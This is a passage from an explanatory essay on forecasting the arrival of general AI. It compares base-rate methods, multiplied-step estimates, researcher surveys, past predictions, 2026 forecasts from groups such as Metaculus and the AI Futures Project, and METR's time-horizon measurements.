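| 2012 (AlexNet) | a year | 1/2 | 40% |
| 1956 | a tenfold increase in training compute | 1/2 | 19% |

Davidson combined several versions of the method and got a chance of about 8% that general intelligence arrives by 2036. Because the results range from 3% to 40%, the method cannot establish any particular probability. It is more useful for arguing against extreme ones, because it shows that 70 years of failure are not enough to justify a chance near zero for the next ten years.

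### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did reach a chance near zero. They entered a contest whose judges put the chance of general intelligence by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Following the contest's definition, they required AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to mean that companies must already be using it on a large scale. They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

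| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| The systems learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
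| A pandemic does not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |

Together these give 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give 1.1%, so most of the pessimism comes from them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. They defend the method by saying that their steps are general enough to cover different routes and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. But it is hard to account fully for how much those successes would help. Once somebody had invented the algorithms and a fast way to train them, many people would be working to make them cheaper, perhaps with help from the systems themselves. Ten unrelated steps with a 60% chance each would all succeed only 0.6% of the time, but if they all depended on one thing, such as how fast research goes, they could all succeed together 60% of the time.

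The 16% also depends on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure in the biological anchors forecast. Raising the 16% to 80% and dropping the requirement for robots, which most mental work does not need, gives 3.3%. That is about eight times the original 0.4% but still well below the judges' range, so the disagreement covers more than one or two steps. Both sides are also making forecasts, and someone who believes the date is unknowable has no more reason to accept 0.4% than 45%.

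### If general intelligence needs a new idea

In "New Paradigms Won't Save You" (2026), Scott Alexander replied to people who expect a long wait for a missing idea. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten took one of his points to be that AI companies are content to scale up their current methods for now, but that if scaling stopped working, they could all have their researchers look for a new paradigm at the same time.

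This would make finding new ideas depend a little more on steady work. Nobody has measured the chance of finding the missing idea in a given year, but suppose it is 2% with today's effort. Researchers would then have an even chance of finding it within 34 years. If ten times the effort gave ten times as many chances, that period would fall to less than three and a half years. The gain would be smaller in practice, because researchers often try the same things.

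One reader cited an argument by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that no amount of further training can turn a system that learned by imitating people into one that keeps learning. Another replied that developers no longer train models only by imitation, and suspected that cost and practicality have held up continual learning more than any technical barrier has. If the second reader is right, continual learning is a poor example of an idea that AI research still lacks.

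Some researchers expect general intelligence soon even though they think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Just over 52% thought general intelligence requires such a breakthrough, and 66% thought general intelligence already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The sample is too small to represent the field.

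### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also tested how people's predictions had turned out. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one year. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. Some people had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, and he used their dates without adjusting them.

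Armstrong and Sotala checked the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

Their most striking result was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. It was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared the actual groups:

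| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but look quite different. The difference doesn't show that any group was more accurate, and people who think general intelligence is near are probably more likely to choose to work on it.

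Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any prediction whose date passes before general intelligence arrives must fail, and long-range predictions have not had time to fail.

The range of dates shows that many of these people were wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that it does not show that the predictions taken together are uninformative. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

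### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked for dates more systematically, by surveying researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks some of them a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed nearly the same from 2016 to 2023, so the results are comparable.

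| Survey taken | People | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the last survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 results.

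The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in December 2024 the date for occupations was 56 years later. Yudkowsky took the similar gap in 2016 as a sign that people were giving numbers for something they could not estimate. A reader of his essay suggested another cause. People had first given dates for four particular jobs and for one they thought machines would take over especially late, so they may have felt obliged to put the date for all occupations later still. Either way, the median can move by half a century with the wording, so it does not precisely measure what researchers believe.

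The change over time is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. The wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so AI has not always been the same distance away for these researchers. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change shows that researchers respond to evidence, though not that they respond correctly. (At 18 years, they have also now reached the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular.)

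Only 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and the data were more than 18 months old when they were published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. This could matter because Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the companies.

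### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes a mathematical model of AI progress.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Central date |
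|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | one system that passes several tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | a harder set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
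| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI coders that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (three authors) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | 2027 |

The institute's dates assume that general intelligence arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. The panel also forecasts opinions more than events, because general intelligence counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has. The institute corrected a similar point in the report behind *Introducing LEAP* after a critic objected to how it described one result. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say rapid progress had happened by 2030,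 rather than giving it a 23% chance of happening.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that developers go as fast as they can. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their preferred method of estimating when AI will replace human programmers, which starts with how much AI speeds them up. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that speed-up as twofold. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months, and that AI can replace the programmers when the speed-up reaches twentyfold. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028.

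Measurements of the starting figure vary a lot. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up. The method gives a date of May 2029 with a starting figure of 1.2 and September 2027 with a figure of 4. Even this large difference therefore changes the date by less than two years, provided the gain keeps doubling at the same rate.

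The authors' own uncertainty was much wider. Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

Three months later, the group moved its dates earlier because of a new report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. All of them now expected AI researchers of the kind in the table to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

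This last milestone is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so differences in definition cannot explain the gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute's panel answered before METR's report came out, which may explain some of the gap. But forecasters who had read the report also disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, put the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complained that people were changing their views because of things they should have noticed months earlier.

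*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) provides other evidence of rapid automation. It reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures the amount of work the agents did, not its value.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve in which a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

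1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour completes 20% of four-hour tasks.

Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If the trend had continued, the best model in November 2025 would have had a horizon of just under two and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of more than five hours in METR's January 2026 table. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which still leaves more than four hours. People who extended the trend were right that horizons would keep growing, but within nine months their estimate was much too low.

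By spring 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven more doublings, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and about four years if they double every seven. Nobody knows whether a working year is the right target. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to replacing human programmers, which is one reason they looked for other methods.

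Their own earlier forecasts provide another test. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might come to exceed human abilities, with 2027 as the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. By August 2026, members of the group judged that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, although the group was assessing its own work.

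Their central dates have moved a lot. Isshiki, who edits a Japanese site about AI, reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that their December 2025 model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Less than a year later, the group was back to 2027. The wide ranges the group gave in August allow for such changes, but readers who remember only the central dates will get a false impression of precision. Isshiki had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, and doubts that any simulation can name the month of a turning point that people recognise only afterwards.

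The METR report also points to a possible calibration failure in the group's model. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. If 1.7 is right, the model was probably too confident. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If the total were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the model might not have been wrong.

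Other forecasters had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at one company makes the 8% look less plausible, though it does not settle the question.

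### From benchmarks to general intelligence

People can forecast some benchmark results reasonably well a year ahead, so those forecasts carry some information. This doesn't mean people can forecast when general intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

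Readers therefore cannot yet tell whose date to believe from a good record of forecasting benchmark scores. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about whether they will lead to automated research, a changed economy or neither. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general intelligence is decades away.

Forecasts based on real work come closer to what people want to know. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was gradual and broad, which makes it easier to extrapolate than sudden jumps. If the trend continues, models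 will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030.

That forecast will be easy to check, but it covers only minimally sufficient work on tasks that suit language models. It leaves out continual learning, where forecasters still have no trend to extend and Popper's argument applies best.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is a more direct test. If developers keep going at full speed and no company has AI researchers of the kind it describes by the end of 2027, the group will have been wrong. If such AI researchers do appear by then, the group will have predicted a large step towards general intelligence about a year in advance. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, as the group wants, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.
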